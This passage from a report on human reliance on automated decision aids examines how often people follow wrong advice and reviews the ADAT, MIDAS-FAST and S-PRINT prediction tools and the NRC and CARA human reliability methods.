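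h varies even more between tasks than between measures. Wrong advice misled people 21 percent of the time in one life-support experiment and 89 percent of the time in the icing simulator. This range is still narrow enough for some decisions, such as choosing between a 95 percent reliable aid and a 99 percent reliable one. People would let through about 10 to 45 errors per 1,000 cases with the first aid and about 2 to 9 with the second. The more reliable aid would therefore result in fewer errors even if it had the highest h in the range and the other had the lowest. The choice between an aid that gives a diagnosis and one that gives a recommendation is much less secure, because their h values may differ by only a few percentage points.

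### Three models that predict how people respond to failures

By 2017, Sebok and Wickens had built the lumberjack effect, and the idea that people are slow to notice very rare failures, into three software tools for aerospace designers. Each tool predicts some aspect of how people will cope when automation does something unexpected.

| Tool | What the user enters | What it predicts | How it performed in tests |
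|---|---|---|---|
| ADAT, for aircraft flight management systems | Layout, wording, modes, display changes and procedures | Traffic-light ratings of six aspects of the design | Ranked three designs in the order that experts expected |
| MIDAS-FAST, for a robotic arm | How much of the steering is automatic | How closely operators watch the arm, and how well they handle a failure | Correlation of 0.97 with results in three conditions |
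| S-PRINT, for long space missions | Features of the automation and its failure, workload and fatigue | Time to detect and repair a fault | Correlations of 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair in four conditions |

All three contain a model of how people notice unexpected events. In this model, people look more often at places that stand out, where they expect something to happen or where an event would matter, and less often at places that take effort to look at. When automation steers the arm, the arm moves more smoothly and operators expect fewer failures. The model therefore predicts that operators will look less at the display that would show the arm going off course, and so take longer to notice a problem. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) had earlier tested a model of visual attention against a meta-analysis of pilots who failed to notice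 unexpected events.

MIDAS-FAST comes closest to predicting h. It was tested in the robotic-arm experiment, in which 36 trained people steered by hand, followed a line showing the recommended path, or watched an autopilot follow the line. On the seventh trial, wrong coordinates sent the arm towards a table. People steering by hand also got the wrong coordinates, so the experiment includes the unaided comparison that many others lack. More automation improved routine performance but worsened the response to the failure, though Wickens reported that the line alone did little harm when it was wrong. The warning that the arm was close to a hazard also failed on that trial, so the results show how people handle two simultaneous failures.

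The correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence because it comes from only three conditions. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly, in the predicted direction, about one time in 13. ADAT's test is even weaker, since a random ranking of three designs would match the expected order one time in six.

S-PRINT is the only one of the three that takes both reliability and degree of automation as inputs. According to Sebok, Wickens and Sargent in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, the tool assigns one penalty for a high degree of automation, another for high reliability and a third if nothing alerts the operator to the failure. It adds the penalties with equal weight and uses the sum to lengthen task times after a failure. For example, a highly automated and very reliable system that keeps displaying bad data from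 a broken sensor gets a larger penalty than one whose screen goes blank.

Adding the penalties implies that a higher degree of automation does the same harm at every level of reliability. The targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues suggests otherwise, because the added harm from recommendations was clear only with the more reliable aid.

The validation experiment didn't test these penalties separately. Participants steered the robotic arm while they managed a simulated life-support system, and at the end the life-support system's aid unexpectedly gave no diagnosis or guidance. The four conditions differed in whether this aid was present and how busy the arm kept people, not in the aid's reliability or degree of automation. With four conditions, the correlation for detection time is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the one for repair time isn't (p = 0.12). Even a high correlation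 wouldn't mean the predicted times were right, since a model that doubled every true time would have a correlation of 1. Sebok and colleagues write that the study let them improve the model. If the published correlations come from the improved version, they overstate how well it would predict new results.

S-PRINT could help a mission planner compare how long astronauts might need to recover from a failure. But it outputs a time, and its test concerned missing advice, so it can't supply a value of h for wrong advice.

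### What human reliability methods offer

Safety engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely someone is to make an error in a task. Most methods start with a base probability and multiply it by factors for conditions such as time pressure or poor training. No published method appears to include a factor for an aid's overall reliability or its degree of automation, though several include something related.

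The NRC's current method is the most detailed. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, give base error probabilities for understanding a situation and for deciding what to do. The NRC tables raise both as key information becomes less reliable:

| Key information | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| May be temporarily unreliable, and staff know this | 0.01 |
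| May be unreliable, and staff probably recognise this | 0.05 |
| Highly uncertain | 0.10 |
| Misleading or inaccurate | 0.30 |

The last row comes closest to a general value of h. If an analyst applied it to both understanding and deciding, the chance of at least one error would be 51 percent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), which is within the range of error rates that experiments have found when advice is wrong. But the value is the same whether the source is right 70 or 99 percent of the time, and whether it offers a diagnosis or a recommendation. The scale describes the information in a particular situation and does not account for the past reliability that led people to trust the source.

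The NRC tables also multiply the probability of an error in carrying out an action by 9 when the division of work between people and automation is unclear. A system that does nearly everything would get no adjustment if that division were clear. A larger factor, 30, applies to errors in understanding and deciding when data may mislead and the procedure doesn't tell people to look for confirmation. This factor is closer to the evidence on cross-checking, but it depends on the procedure rather than on the aid.

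In the draft database, Xing and colleagues found few automation studies that reported error rates, which helps explain the gap. Most studies had measured workload, trust or task-specific scores instead. The only result for decision-making alone came from an experiment in which every pilot made the wrong decision after getting wrong advice. Xing and colleagues concluded that the data were too few to derive a range or a typical effect.

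Some of the results they collected can't be converted into h. For example, air traffic controllers with an 80 percent reliable aid resolved 11 percent of conflicts incorrectly, or 6 percent when they also had a display showing the aircraft's altitudes. If the 11 percent covers all conflicts, h could be anywhere from zero (if every error occurred when the aid was right) to 0.55 (if every error occurred when it was wrong).

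Air traffic control has its own method for estimating human error, CARA. In *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, Gibson and Kirwan list "trust in system" among the conditions that can increase error, but leave its value blank. They allow unreliable instruments to multiply the error probability by at most 1.6, which would raise the chance of failing to identify a routine conflict from 1 to 1.6 percent. They based these factors on a review of existing methods, including HEART, NARA, SPAR-H and CREAM, so the blank suggests that those methods had no suitable number for trust either. They also say that their approach doesn't focus on errors of commission.

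An analyst therefore has to measure h or assume a range for it. A useful trial would have one group of staff work with the aid and another work without it on the same cases, including some that the aid gets wrong. The aided group would provide e and h, and the unaided group would show how many of the errors people would have made anyway. If the decision stays the same across the plausible range of h, a small trial is enough. If it depends on whether a recommendation raises h by five points or by 20, the trial may need hundreds of people or many failures per person. Showing each person many failures, however, would teach participants to expect failures that the staff will rarely see.
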